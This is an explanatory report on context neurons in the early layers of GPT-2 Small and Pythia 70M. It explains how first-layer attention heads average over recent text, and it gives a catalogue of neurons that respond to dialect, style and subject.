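# Contextual features in the early-layer neurons of small language models

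## What are early-layer neurons and contextual features?

A language model predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Almost all current language models are transformers, which are neural networks made of a stack of layers. Each layer contains thousands of simple units called neurons. Many neurons respond to a particular word or phrase. Others respond to the kind of text the word is in, such as French, program code, or English with British spelling. A property like this, which belongs to a whole stretch of text, is called a contextual feature, and a neuron whose activation depends mainly on a contextual feature is called a context neuron.

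Context neurons, which respond to properties of the surrounding text, appear as early as the first layer. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (Gibson, 2025) found hundreds of them in the first layer of GPT-2 Small, a model OpenAI released in 2019. One, neuron 704, activates on Commonwealth English rather than American English. Because little computation comes before the first layer, it may be possible to trace a fairly abstract property of a text back to individual words.

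### From text to prediction

Suppose a model is given the text "The mayor of London praised the players'" and must assign a probability to every possible continuation. Both "behaviour" and "behavior" are candidates, but the word "London", several words earlier, makes "behaviour" more likely.

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are common words and fragments of rarer ones. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens. The cuts can look arbitrary. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) give the example of "Harvard", which is one token with a space in front of it and two, "Har" and "vard", without. The model then looks up each token's embedding, which in GPT-2 Small is a vector of 768 numbers. GPT-2 adds a second learned vector that depends only on the token's position, so the same word has a different starting vector as the third token than as the three-hundredth.

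From here on each position in the text has its own running vector, the residual stream. Layers do not overwrite the stream, they add to it. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the update at layer i as

rᵢ = rᵢ₋₁ + aᵢ + mᵢ

where a is the output of the layer's attention heads and m is the output of its MLP block (for "multilayer perceptron", also known as the feed-forward block).

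Attention heads carry information between positions. At the last token of the London sentence, a head gives a score to every position so far, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and copies in a weighted mix of information from those positions. If "London" gets some of the weight, some of its information reaches the last token, where the model makes its prediction.

The MLP block processes each position separately, and tokens interact only through attention. *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers* (2025) describes this division as standard for the architecture. An MLP neuron can therefore respond to context only if attention has already brought information about that context to the position being processed.

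After the last layer, the model compares the final vector with one vector for each token in the vocabulary. This gives every possible next token a score, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

### What one neuron computes

Let x be the residual stream at one position, after a rescaling step called layer normalisation. A neuron has a vector of input weights w, a bias b and a vector of output weights v. It computes

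z = w · x + b
a = GELU(z)

and adds a × v to the residual stream. The number z is the pre-activation. GELU is a smooth curve that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and flattens large negative ones to almost nothing: an input of 3 comes out as about 3.00, an input of −3 as about −0.004. Training fixes the vector v, so the text determines only how much of it the neuron adds.

Gibson estimated how much each word in the preceding text moves z for neuron 704, relying almost entirely on the model's weights. "London", "whilst" and "programme" raise z, while "Texas", "gotten" and "baseball" lower it. The information travels through attention heads that, according to Gibson's earlier post *Contextual attention heads in the first layer of GPT-2*, in effect summarize roughly the previous 50 tokens.

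Single neurons are not obviously the right thing to study, because a model could just as well spread its features over arbitrary combinations of them. We might expect features to align with single neurons because a nonlinearity is applied to each neuron. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) make this argument in *Toy Models of Superposition* by contrast with vectors that have no nonlinearity applied to them, such as word embeddings. If you transform all the word embeddings in a model and undo the transformation in the weights that read them, the model behaves exactly as before. The fifth number in an embedding therefore has no special status, and the same is true of the residual stream.

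The nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, so the choice of axes matters. Suppose two neurons have pre-activations (3, −3) and, for simplicity, the nonlinearity sets negative numbers to zero. The result is (3, 0). Rotating the pair by 45 degrees first gives (4.24, 0), which the nonlinearity doesn't change, and rotating back gives (3, −3) instead of (3, 0). Elhage and colleagues call such a set of axes a privileged basis, and they use the word "neuron" only for its directions.

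"Privileged" means only that training encourages features to line up with neurons, and Elhage and colleagues stress that they often don't. The evidence from real models is that they sometimes do. Gurnee and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise compound words such as "social security" from one unit at a time, and single neurons did better than random mixtures of neurons. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* compared GPT-2 models trained from five different random starting points. Between 1% and 5% of neurons had counterparts that activated on the same inputs. Those neurons usually had a clear interpretation, but this isn't evidence that the rest do.

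Partly for this reason, many researchers turned from neurons to sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few learned directions. Interest in neurons has since partly revived. Arora and colleagues studied how Llama 3.1 8B, a model about 65 times the size of GPT-2 Small, chooses between singular and plural verbs. About 200 neurons accounted for the choice almost completely. They needed about a hundred times as many units to describe the same computation using the coordinates of the MLP block's output, which has no privileged basis.

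In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) searched the same Llama model for small groups of neurons that do the same job across many prompts. They found thousands, but such a group explained the contribution of at least one layer on only 10.3% of new prompts. So there is good reason to inspect neurons, but none to expect every neuron to make sense.

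### Token, phrase and context

Researchers have not agreed on a definition of a feature. Elhage and colleagues consider three and tentatively choose a property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. Gurnee and colleagues define a feature more loosely, as a property of the input that most people would recognise, and their definition is sufficient here.

The word "return" can appear in a Go program, in a Python program, and in the sentence "She filed her tax return late." A neuron that responds to "return" in all three texts responds to a token feature, because the current token is the same in each. The phrase "tax return", which appears only in the third text, is an n-gram feature, a property of a short run of adjacent tokens. "This is Go code" is a contextual feature. It holds for "return" in the Go program and also for the brackets and variable names on the lines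 above it. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that responds to this contextual feature in Pythia 1B, a larger model than the ones this report focuses on. Many programming languages have a "return" keyword, but the neuron activates on it only in Go.

Detecting these features also takes different kinds of evidence. To detect "social security", a neuron needs the current token and one attention head that fetches the previous token, and the phrase is either present or absent. Detecting French may require adding up many weak clues, and a text can be more or less French, such as an English article full of French names. Several contexts can also apply at once, as in an angry French text about law, whereas no token can complete both "social security" and "prime factors".

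A monosemantic neuron activates for exactly one feature. How strict this definition is depends on what counts as one feature. For example, a neuron that activates for knives, forks and spoons might be considered monosemantic if cutlery counts as one feature.

A polysemantic neuron activates for several unrelated features. Neuron 111 in layer 1 of the small language model Pythia 70M responds to both "prime factors" and the fragment "International Coven". When it activates, later layers receive an ambiguous signal about which of the two is present.

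In superposition, a network stores more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several shared neurons. In one of the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, five features fit into two dimensions as the corners of a pentagon. The features interfere, because one active feature looks like weak activity in its neighbours, but this does little harm when features are rarely active at the same time.

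*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes polysemanticity, which researchers observe in a neuron, from superposition, which is one possible explanation of it. Features could also not line up with individual neurons, which would make the neurons polysemantic even if there were enough of them to represent each feature separately. Shilov and colleagues cite a 2026 proposal by Cammarata that much apparent polysemanticity comes from generalisation across patterns that are in fact related.

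Phrases are well suited to superposition because only one can end at any given token. Contextual features stay active over long stretches of text, so Gurnee and colleagues guessed that it would be worth dedicating whole neurons to them to avoid interference. This guess led them to look for context neurons.

### GPT-2 Small and Pythia 70M

Most work on context neurons in small models uses two model families, GPT-2 and Pythia. OpenAI introduced GPT-2 in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019), and GPT-2 Small is its smallest version. The research group EleutherAI built Pythia to study how models learn. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes 16 models, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same public data in the same order, with 154 saved snapshots of each. The data, a collection called the Pile, is mainly English but includes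 European Parliament proceedings in many languages, so even the smallest Pythia model was trained on some French and German.

| | GPT-2 Small | Pythia 70M |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 124 million | 70 million |
| Layers | 12 | 6 |
| Width of the residual stream | 768 | 512 |
| Attention heads per layer | 12 | 8 |
| Neurons per layer | 3,072 | 2,048 |
| Neurons in all | 36,864 | 12,288 |
| Position information | learned vector, added to the embedding | rotation inside the attention heads |
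| Attention and MLP | one after the other | in parallel |

(Gurnee and colleagues used the first release of Pythia, which EleutherAI has since updated. A neuron number from their study may not match the current models.)

The last row of the table has a large consequence for context neurons. In GPT-2, a layer first adds the output of its attention heads to the residual stream, and the MLP block reads the result:

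y = x + Attention(x), then y + MLP(y)

leaving out the normalisation steps. In Pythia both read the same input, and the layer adds up their outputs at the end:

x + Attention(x) + MLP(x)

EleutherAI had already used this arrangement in a larger model, and *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022) gives efficiency as the main reason. Biderman and colleagues kept it for every size of Pythia, despite the usual advice against it for models below 6 billion parameters. They found no loss of performance compared with similar models.

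In Pythia's layer 0, however, x is only the embedding of the current token, which does not include its position. Each neuron there therefore has one fixed activation for each token in the vocabulary and cannot detect context, whatever its weights are. Its activation on "return", for example, is the same in Go, in Python and in an English sentence. Pythia's neurons can detect context only from layer 1 onward, where their input includes the output of layer 0's attention heads. In GPT-2, the layer-0 neurons already receive the output of attention, which is why Gibson could find a dialect neuron there.

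*Investigating the Role of Feed-Forward Networks in Transformers* (2023) defends the parallel design by arguing that attention's output is small compared with the residual stream it is added to, so an MLP block doesn't need it as input. That may well be right about a model's overall performance, but in the first layer, attention's output is the only source of information about the rest of the text.

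"Early" here means the first quarter of a model's layers, where Gurnee and colleagues saw signs of especially heavy superposition. In GPT-2 Small, that is layers 0, 1 and 2. In Pythia 70M, a quarter of the model is one and a half layers, so layer 0 is early and layer 1 is borderline. Neurons in layer 0 of Pythia 70M receive no information about context, so layer 1 is the only place to look for an early context neuron in that model. People sometimes mention a well-studied Pythia 70M neuron that responds to German text alongside the first-layer neurons of GPT-2, but it is in layer 3. That is the fourth of Pythia 70M's six layers and past the middle of the model, though the same layer in GPT-2 Small would be only a third of the way through.

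## How can a first-layer neuron tell what kind of text it is in?

In GPT-2 Small, a first-layer neuron can get information about the surrounding text only from the layer's twelve attention heads. Gibson identified six heads that can carry it and found that their combined effect is close to a weighted average. Each earlier token raises or lowers the neuron's pre-activation by a fixed amount, weighted so that recent tokens count for more. Word order otherwise makes no difference.

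Attention does not obviously reduce to anything so simple, because the weight a head gives to a token depends on which token it is, how far back it is, the current token, and every other token in the text. Gibson handles these dependencies one at a time, making an approximation at each step and then checking the result against the real model.

### Splitting attention into position and content

For each head, the model computes a query vector from the current position and a key vector from every position so far. The attention score of a position is the dot product of the query with that position's key, divided by a constant. The softmax then exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the sum of all the results.

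In the first layer of GPT-2, a key comes from the sum of the token's embedding and the vector for its position. Layer normalisation first divides this sum by its length, which depends on both vectors. Without this division, the key and the score would each split exactly into a token part and a position part.

Gibson gets around this using two properties of GPT-2 Small's weights. Token embeddings are nearly at right angles to position vectors (their cosine similarity is below 0.15 at every position), so the length of their sum depends almost entirely on their separate lengths. The length of the position vector also changes slowly from one position to the next, so for a token near the current one, using the current position's vector gives almost the right length. Embedding lengths do vary between tokens, which can change the total by about 20% either way. Gibson made the formula most accurate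 at nearby positions, where most heads in this layer put most of their attention.

After this step, each score is approximately a positional part plus a content part, and exponentiating turns the sum into a product. Let c(xᵢ) be the exponentiated content part for the token xᵢ at position i. Let pᵢ be the exponentiated positional part, rescaled so that all the p's add up to one. Then

weight on position i = pᵢ × c(xᵢ) / D

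D = p₁ × c(x₁) + p₂ × c(x₂) + … + pₙ × c(xₙ)

The p's make up the head's positional kernel. If every token in the text were identical, the c's would cancel and the attention weights would equal the p's. The content weight c(x) measures how much extra attention a token gets because of which token it is.

In a three-token text with made-up kernel weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 and content weights of 1, 2 and 1, the products are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.5. Their sum, D, is 1.3, and dividing by it gives attention weights of 0.15, 0.46 and 0.38. The middle token's higher content weight raises its share from 30% to 46% and lowers the shares of the other two tokens, although nothing about those tokens has changed.

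To check the split, Gibson rebuilt attention patterns from the approximate keys and compared them with the real ones on 100 texts from OpenWebText, a public recreation of GPT-2's training data. Typically, about 5% of the attention was misplaced, which limits the error in a neuron's prediction. For example, if a token could push the neuron up or down by at most 7, misplacing 5% of the attention could change the result by at most 0.7, and only if all of it moved from a token at one extreme to a token at the other. The error should be much smaller when a neuron adds up small contributions from many tokens.

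### Which heads average over the text

The kernels of the twelve first-layer heads fall into three types. Gibson's March 2025 post *Positional kernels of attention heads* sorts them as follows, numbering the heads from 0 to 11:

| Kernel | Heads | Where the weight goes |
|---|---|---|
| Local | 3, 4, 7 | about the last 5 tokens |
| Slowly decaying | 0, 1, 2, 6, 8, 9, 10 | mostly the last 50 or so tokens |
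| Close to uniform | 5, 11 | the whole text so far |

A head's kernel keeps roughly the same shape as the current position moves along the text, and it depends only weakly on the current token. It therefore makes sense to describe a head with one kernel instead of a separate one for each token in the vocabulary.

Local heads are good at joining neighbouring tokens, such as "Har" and "vard", but they don't reach far enough back to reveal much about the kind of text. Head 5 can reach any earlier token, but it mainly attends to earlier copies of the current one. Head 1 does the same over a shorter distance, so Gibson leaves it out even though its kernel decays slowly.

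The other six slowly decaying heads are 0, 2, 6, 8, 9 and 10. Their content weights vary relatively little from token to token, so each head comes close to averaging over the recent text. *Positional kernels of attention heads* calls heads of this type "contextual attention heads". Head 10 is a less clear example because other researchers have also classified it as a head that detects duplicates.

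The six kernels are also similar to one another, so Gibson replaces them with a single median kernel. The heads may copy different information from the word "London", but they all average over nearly the same stretch of text with nearly the same weights. When the heads share one kernel, adding up their six averages gives the same result as adding up what they copy from each token and then averaging once, so we can treat them as one large head.

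### Why the denominator is stable

We still don't have a simple average, because the denominator D includes every token in the text. Changing one word therefore changes the weight on all the others. If D were constant, each token would contribute separately, and we could work out the effect of "London" without knowing the rest of the text.

Gibson has a statistical argument for why D should be nearly constant. Fix the current token and its position, and suppose that the earlier tokens are independent random draws from one distribution, which describes how common each token is in this kind of text. The content weights c(x₁), c(x₂) and so on are then independent random numbers with the same variance, V. Multiplying a random number by p multiplies its variance by p², and the variances of independent numbers add up. So

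Var(D) = (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ₋₁²) × V

The sum stops at n − 1 because the current token is fixed and adds no variance.

If the kernel spreads its weight evenly over m tokens, every p is 1/m, and the sum of squares is m × (1/m²) = 1/m. For a broad head that averages over 50 tokens, the variance of D is therefore V/50, and its standard deviation is that of a single content weight divided by √50, or about 7. For a local head that averages over 5 tokens, the divisor is only about 2.2. If the standard deviation of content weights is half their mean, the standard deviation of D is about 7% of its mean for the broad head and 22% for the local one.

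Real kernels fade out gradually, so it is less clear how many tokens they average over. *Positional kernels of attention heads* defines an "effective token count" as one divided by the sum of the squared kernel weights, which equals m when the weight is spread evenly over m tokens. For example, a hypothetical kernel that shrinks by 4% with each step back has an effective token count of 49 and puts 87% of its weight on the last 50 tokens.

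Words in real text are not independent draws. An article may have one paragraph full of names and another full of figures. The argument gives a reason to expect a stable denominator, but the stability has to be confirmed by measurement. Gibson put "the" at successive positions in several texts and computed D each time. For each of the six heads, D stayed moderately stable over the course of a text.

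The statistical argument applies within one kind of text. Two kinds could each have a stable denominator but at quite different values, so one value of D may not work for all texts. In head 2, for example, the denominator settled around one value for a Java program and another for prose. Gibson therefore also compared the denominator across 1,000 OpenWebText texts at the middle of GPT-2's 1,024-token window, again with "the" as the current token. The values clustered around a common centre, tightly for some heads and loosely for heads 0, 6 and 8.

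These three heads treat stop words (very common words like "the" and "of") differently from other words, so their denominators depend on how many stop words the text contains. *Positional kernels of attention heads* had already singled out heads 6 and 8. It estimated that a fixed denominator would cause an error of at most about 25% for these two on ordinary prose, and much less for the other heads.

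The shape of the kernel makes D an average over many tokens, which keeps it steady within a text. D is also similar across most texts, but this is an empirical fact about GPT-2 Small and the texts in OpenWebText, and it does not hold for unusual texts.

### From attention to token contributions

A head also transforms the vectors it copies, and the neuron's input weights turn the result into a number. Let uₕ(x) be the amount that head h would add to the neuron's pre-activation if it gave all its attention to token x. With a shared kernel and constant denominators, the six heads together add approximately

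p₁ × t(x₁) + p₂ × t(x₂) + … + pₙ × t(xₙ)

where t(x) is the sum of cₕ(x) × uₕ(x) / Dₕ over the six heads. The number t(x) is the token contribution of x to this neuron. (It also includes the scale of the layer normalisation before the MLP block, which hardly varies for a given position and current token.) Gibson calls the whole approximation the contextual circuit.

Everything in this formula comes from the model's weights except the six denominators, which depend on what text is like. Gibson estimates them by running the model on a single "calibration text" with an average share of stop words.

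In the first layer, the query depends only on the current token and its position, so Gibson also fixes the token as "the" and the position at 512. "The" is a natural choice because it appears in almost every kind of English text and gives little information about which kind it is in. Strictly speaking, the resulting contributions apply only when the current token is "the".

After this, the model doesn't need to process any more text. The formula gives one contribution for each pairing of a neuron in the layer with a token in the vocabulary, or about 154 million numbers. The paper's experiments took less than ten minutes in total on one modest graphics processor.

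A neuron that responds strongly to context should have many tokens with large contributions. Gibson therefore ranked neurons by the size of their twentieth-largest contribution, positive or negative, and set the threshold low enough to keep at least 100 neurons. *Positional kernels of attention heads* had used the single largest contribution, so a neuron could qualify because of one odd token. Most of the neurons Gibson selected have top contributing tokens that clearly belong together, such as words from astronomy or programming.

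The method can find contexts that are absent from the calibration text, so it avoids one possible circularity. For example, it found that neuron 704 responds to Commonwealth English, even though the neuron was inactive on that text. The text supplies only the overall scale of each head's output, and the list of British and American words comes from the weights.

### A worked example

In the text "London fans favour the colour of the", the final "the" is the current token. We assume each word is one token. The kernel weights and contributions in the table are invented, and the kernel is much shorter than a real one to keep the arithmetic simple. Where there are two spellings, the British one comes first.

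| Word | Kernel weight | Contribution | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| London | 0.08 | +6 | +0.48 |
| fans | 0.10 | −1 | −0.10 |
| favour / favor | 0.12 | +7 / −7 | +0.84 / −0.84 |
| the | 0.14 | 0 | 0 |
| colour / color | 0.16 | +6 / −6 | +0.96 / −0.96 |
| of | 0.19 | 0 | 0 |
| the | 0.21 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **1.00** | | **+2.18 / −1.42** |

The heads add 2.18 to the neuron's pre-activation when the spellings are British, but subtract 1.42 when they are American, because the two American spellings outweigh "London". If the bias and the neuron's other inputs add −1, the pre-activations are 1.18 and −2.42. GELU turns these into activations of about 1.04 and −0.02, so the neuron is active for the British version and nearly inactive for the American one.

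Now suppose the denominators estimated from the calibration text are wrong, and the true ones are 25% larger for all six heads. The totals shrink to 1.74 and −1.14, but neither changes sign, so a rough estimate of the denominators can be good enough to work out what a neuron responds to. If the error differs between heads, however, the balance between tokens can shift too.

In a real kernel, no single word has this much influence. With the invented kernel that shrinks by 4% per step, a token five steps back has a weight of about 0.03, so a contribution of 6 moves the pre-activation by only 0.2. A large change requires several British words in the recent text.

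### The likeness to Naive Bayes

Gibson compares this calculation to Naive Bayes, an old method for classifying documents by counting words. To tell British from American English, a Naive Bayes classifier scores each word by how much more common it is in British text. If "colour" is 20 times as common there, it adds the natural logarithm of 20, about 3, to the document's score. A word more common in American text lowers the score, and a word equally common in both leaves it unchanged. The method is called "naive" because it treats words as independent evidence and ignores their order.

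Token contributions play the same role as these logarithms, so the words that lower neuron 704's pre-activation matter as much as those that raise it. For example, "color" is evidence against British English, not just a lack of evidence for it.

The comparison is only approximate, though. Naive Bayes adds up the evidence, so 200 words of British text give a much higher score than 50. The heads take an average, so the neuron's input depends on the density of British words, not their total number. Training also doesn't force the contributions to equal the logarithms that Naive Bayes would use.

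The highest average comes from text that repeats a token with a large contribution, not from typical British prose. According to *Positional kernels of attention heads*, the OpenWebText passages that activate neuron 704 most strongly are mainly price lists full of "£" signs. Some automated tools that label neurons from such examples concluded that it was about money, an error that is easy to see from the list of token contributions.

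An averaging neuron also responds to a word the same way regardless of why it appears. In an American article about a trip to London and Manchester, the city names push neuron 704 towards British English even if the author uses American spellings. The surrounding American words may cancel this effect, but only by outweighing the names.

### How accurate is the approximation?

To measure the six heads' actual contribution to each context neuron, Gibson ran GPT-2 Small on 1,000 OpenWebText texts with "the" substituted at the position of interest, then multiplied the heads' output by the neuron's input weights. The formula is meant to predict this product. Across the context neurons, the median correlation between predicted and actual contributions was 0.9485, and the median share of variance left unexplained was 14.26%.

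Correlation, unlike unexplained variance, ignores errors of scale and any constant offset. A median correlation of 0.9485 therefore corresponds to about 10% unexplained variance once those errors are corrected as well as possible (1 − 0.9485² ≈ 0.10). The actual median is a little higher. This comparison is rough because the two medians may come from different neurons, but the gap fits Gibson's observation that the predictions for some neurons have a small systematic bias. Gibson has no explanation for the bias.

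This is good evidence that the six heads do roughly what the formula describes. It's weaker evidence about the neurons' full behaviour, because the test leaves out the other six heads and every current token except "the". In an earlier post, the first on the subject, Gibson tried the harder task of predicting a neuron's whole input. Individual predictions in that post, from early 2025, were off by about 0.5 but usually fell on the correct side of the neuron's threshold. Gibson cautioned that errors of this size could matter if later layers use the neuron's exact activation and not just whether it is on. The paper's test over 1,000 texts gives a firmer result, but it covers a narrower quantity than the neuron's whole input.

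The approximation does worse on texts with an unusual share of stop words. When Gibson tested neuron 1710, which responds to religious writing, on the Bible, the approximation consistently underestimated the heads' contribution, as we'd expect if the denominators from the calibration text were too large for the Bible. Computer programs are also a problem, because their denominators are outliers in heads 6 and 8.

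The formula is less reliable on the Bible and computer code, which is a problem because both are good examples of the distinctive contexts that such neurons pick out. One remedy is to calibrate the formula on a program when studying code. Gibson also suggests sorting texts into groups with similar denominators and using a different set of values for each group. Both make the formula more accurate, but they require the researcher to know something about the text in advance, whereas the model computes the exact denominator every time.

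### Beyond the first layer of GPT-2 Small

The mechanism is easiest to establish in the first layer because each position there contains only one token and its position vector. In later layers, each position also holds information from other tokens. The model may also have developed new kinds of position information, such as which sentence of a paragraph a token is in, that a fixed position vector can't represent. *Positional kernels of attention heads* estimates kernels in later layers by averaging each head's keys over about 500 texts, but treats the results only as a rough guide. Many heads in the second layer appear to be almost purely positional. The post takes this as a hint that GPT-2 Small first builds a summary of the surrounding text, then handles more detailed patterns in the third and fourth layers.

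Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) provide some independent support for replacing attention with fixed averages in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*. For every pair of common tokens, they measured each head's average attention from one token to the other. Starting from GPT-2 Small's embeddings and using only these averages in place of the real attention patterns, they predicted the average residual-stream vector of each of the 1,000 most common tokens, layer by layer. After subtracting the overall mean, the cosine similarity between the predicted and true averages stayed above 0.9 through the middle layers and above 0.75 at the last layer.

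However, this result shows only that attention is simple on average, and averaging over all texts removes the differences that a context neuron responds to. Adler and colleagues also have a version for individual texts that is closer to Gibson's formula. It takes the average attention between each pair of tokens and rescales it to add up to one over the tokens present. This recomputes the denominator for each text, whereas Gibson's formula keeps it fixed, but it ignores how far apart the tokens are. Real heads depart from this estimate when they handle syntax, depend on position, or pick up a pattern from earlier in the same text.

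When they gave every current token the same average attention pattern, their predictions became worse, and the gap grew with depth. Using "the" as the current token throughout is therefore probably safer in the first layer than in later ones.

### The difficulty with rotary position embeddings

It is harder to determine whether the smallest Pythia models use the same mechanism, because they handle position differently. Their rotary position embeddings leave the token embedding unchanged and rotate parts of the query and key by an angle that depends on position. Gibson analyzes only models that add position vectors and models that use T5's or ALiBi's scheme, which adds a number to each attention score based on the distance between tokens. These two schemes are easier to analyze than GPT-2's because the positional part of the score is already separate.

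Gopalakrishnan, Csordás and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling the "What" and "Where" with Polar Coordinate Positional Embedding*, show algebraically why rotary embeddings don't split in this way. The method divides the query and the key into pairs of numbers, which we can picture as arrows in a plane. Each pair adds to the score

(length of query arrow) × (length of key arrow) × cos(s × θ + φₖ − φ_q)

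Here s is the key's position minus the query's, θ is the speed at which this pair rotates, and φₖ and φ_q are the angles of the key and query arrows before rotation. The key's token affects both the length of its arrow and its angle φₖ. Because φₖ is inside the cosine with s, the distance that gives the highest score can depend on the token. A head could give "London" the most weight ten tokens back and "Texas" the most weight fourteen tokens back, so no single positional kernel would describe both.

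The same researchers trained small models to find the letter a given number of places from another letter in a string. Models with rotary embeddings reached 11% accuracy, while models with a modified scheme that keeps content and position separate reached 95%. Mixing content and position can therefore greatly reduce accuracy on a task that requires separating them. This doesn't show that the heads in Pythia mix them heavily, since a trained model might use its rotary embeddings in a way that keeps the interaction small.

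Gibson became more cautious about this during 2025. *Positional kernels of attention heads* proposed a kernel that depends on both the query and the key, and reported that the dependence on the key is often weak in practice, in which case the original analysis would still apply. The later paper points out that a rotary head could favour one token at even positions and another at odd positions, or even perform a different function at each. A preliminary look at Pythia models could not rule this out.

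A rotary model could still plausibly average over its text if a head relied mainly on the pairs that rotate slowly, as Gibson's first post suggested. The post cited *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues, 2024), which disputes the common belief that rotary embeddings are useful because they make attention fade with distance. Gibson's suggestion is reasonable for Pythia 70M, where each head's queries and keys have 64 numbers each and the model rotates only 16 of them, as eight pairs. The fastest pair turns by about 57 degrees per token, but the slowest turns by less than one degree over 50 tokens, so its contribution to the attention score hardly depends on distance within that range. The other 48 numbers don't rotate.

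Experiments on Pythia also give some evidence that fixed averages can replace rotary attention for part of training. Adler and colleagues replaced every attention head with its average pattern in partly trained Pythia models with 160 million, 1.4 billion and 12 billion parameters. Early in training, the simplified models predicted real text as well as the originals. A gap appeared around the time Pythia learns to continue sequences it has seen earlier in the same text, and it kept growing. Some heads in a finished model may well still average while others do something more complicated, but this experiment can't identify them because it replaced all the heads at once.

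Another approach would be to test the heads' behaviour without splitting the scores. *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads* (2026) tests heads by shuffling the tokens of a text. If the attention weights stay at the same positions, the head is positional, and if they move with the tokens, it is symbolic. A head that averages over recent text, almost regardless of which tokens are in it, should come out as mostly positional. The test works on rotary models, so it could help to find averaging heads in layer 0 of Pythia 70M, but it would not show which words raise or lower a layer-1 neuron's activation.

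## Which dialects, styles and subjects do first-layer neurons respond to?

Gibson used token contributions to catalogue 155 context neurons in the first layer of GPT-2 Small, about 5% of the layer. The catalogue lists the tokens that raise each neuron's pre-activation the most. Most of the neurons respond to a subject, such as astronomy or card games. A smaller group responds to a way of writing, and Gibson identifies only two, neurons 704 and 300, as responding to a dialect.

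### The catalogue

| Kind | Neuron | Responds to | Some of its top tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialect | 704, 300 | Commonwealth English | colour, whilst, programme, BBC |
| Style | 760 | informal language | 'll, kinda, anyway, annoying |
| Style | 734 | news reporting | told, spokesman, insisted, reporters |
| Style | 453 | instructional text | example, Consider, Below, diagram |
| Style | 2533 | old-fashioned prose | upon, hath, seldom, mankind |
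| Subject | 28 | low-level programming | int, struct, void, char |
| Subject | 141 | Java programming | import, extends, throws, Java |
| Subject | 508 | astronomy | Jupiter, telescope, galaxies, Hubble |
| Subject | 380 | Christianity | God, Christ, Lord, Holy |
| Subject | 198 | law enforcement | arrested, custody, warrant, felony |
| Period | 1621 | wartime | troops, battle, German, Medal |

Some neurons respond to quite narrow subjects, such as American football (neuron 899), motor racing (2473) and photography (2687). The subjects also overlap a lot. Fourteen of the catalogue's labels contain the word "programming". Neuron 28 leans towards C and neuron 141 towards Java, but "const", "struct" and "static" are top tokens for both.

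The style neurons rely more on words that could appear in a text about anything, such as "Consider" and "Below", which are as common in a chemistry textbook as in a guide to grammar. Style and subject sometimes overlap, though. The top tokens of the news neuron, 734, include words tied to particular subjects, such as "Brexit", "MPs" and "midfield", as well as "told" and "spokesman".

Neuron 1621 seems to respond to a historical period as well as to the subject of war. In Gibson's first post on the topic, from February 2025, its top tokens included the years 1917, 1918, 1942, 1943 and 1944, while the tokens that lowered its activation most suggested the twenty-first century. Gibson proposed that the neuron detects "war" minus "21st century". The catalogue supports this, since it lists a separate neuron for current wars, 1733, whose top tokens include "militants", "humanitarian" and "CNN".

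The February post also reported neurons for Spanish text and emotive language. Neither label appears in the catalogue, but two entries are similar. Neuron 821's top tokens include the Spanish words "que", "por" and "del", along with "Mexico", "Garcia" and "pitcher", so an English article about Mexican baseball might activate it too. Neuron 815's top tokens include "anger", "joy" and "feelings", though its label is about psychology.

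*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) provides independent evidence that GPT-2 Small detects subjects this early. It applied sparse autoencoders to the output of the attention heads and found features for cars and for Apple technology in layer 0. It also found that head 9, one of Gibson's six averaging heads, tracks long-range context such as headlines and sequential lists. Researchers have tended to look for style much later in a model. *Atomic Literary Styling* (2025), for example, searched for literary-style neurons in the last third of the larger GPT-2 Medium.

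### How many context neurons are there?

Gibson has given several different neuron counts. In *positional kernels of attention heads*, a threshold of 5.0 on the largest token contribution left about 100 neurons. For the later paper, Gibson applied the same threshold to the twentieth-largest contribution, aiming for at least 100 neurons, and reported "hundreds" in the abstract.

A neuron's largest contribution can't be smaller than its twentieth-largest, so the later rule should keep fewer neurons, but it kept at least 155. This may be because the later rule also counts large negative contributions. Gibson also changed the approximation for layer normalisation between the two works, which may have made the contributions larger overall.

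"Hundreds" could still be correct, because Gibson removed some neurons before publishing the catalogue and did not report how many. The catalogue is missing at least neuron 1710, which responds to religious writing.

The threshold of 5.0 is also arbitrary, and a lower one would give a longer list. It therefore makes more sense to say that at least 5% of the layer responds strongly to context than to look for an exact number of context neurons.

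### How the neurons got their labels

Gibson gave the top 50 tokens for each neuron to DeepSeek R1, a language model, and asked it to name the topic. He explained in the prompt that the contributions work like Naive Bayes. He also told R1 to omit the bottom tokens if they were generic, and to list any tokens that seemed out of place as "leniencies".

The prompt also told R1 to leave out neurons with many "glitch tokens", defined as tokens that don't look like common words or that start without a space. This definition is broad, because most of GPT-2's word tokens include the space before the word, so a token without one is often the middle or end of a longer word. Text in other languages contains many such fragments, because GPT-2's tokenizer has few whole words for them. R1 could therefore easily have misclassified a neuron for Spanish text as a glitch neuron, which may be why the catalogue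 has no entry for Spanish text.

The prompt also told R1 to leave out neurons that seemed inappropriate or offensive. Gibson reports excluding several neurons that appear to encode stereotypes about gender, race and other protected characteristics. This is understandable, but these neurons also respond to context, and some might respond to dialects.

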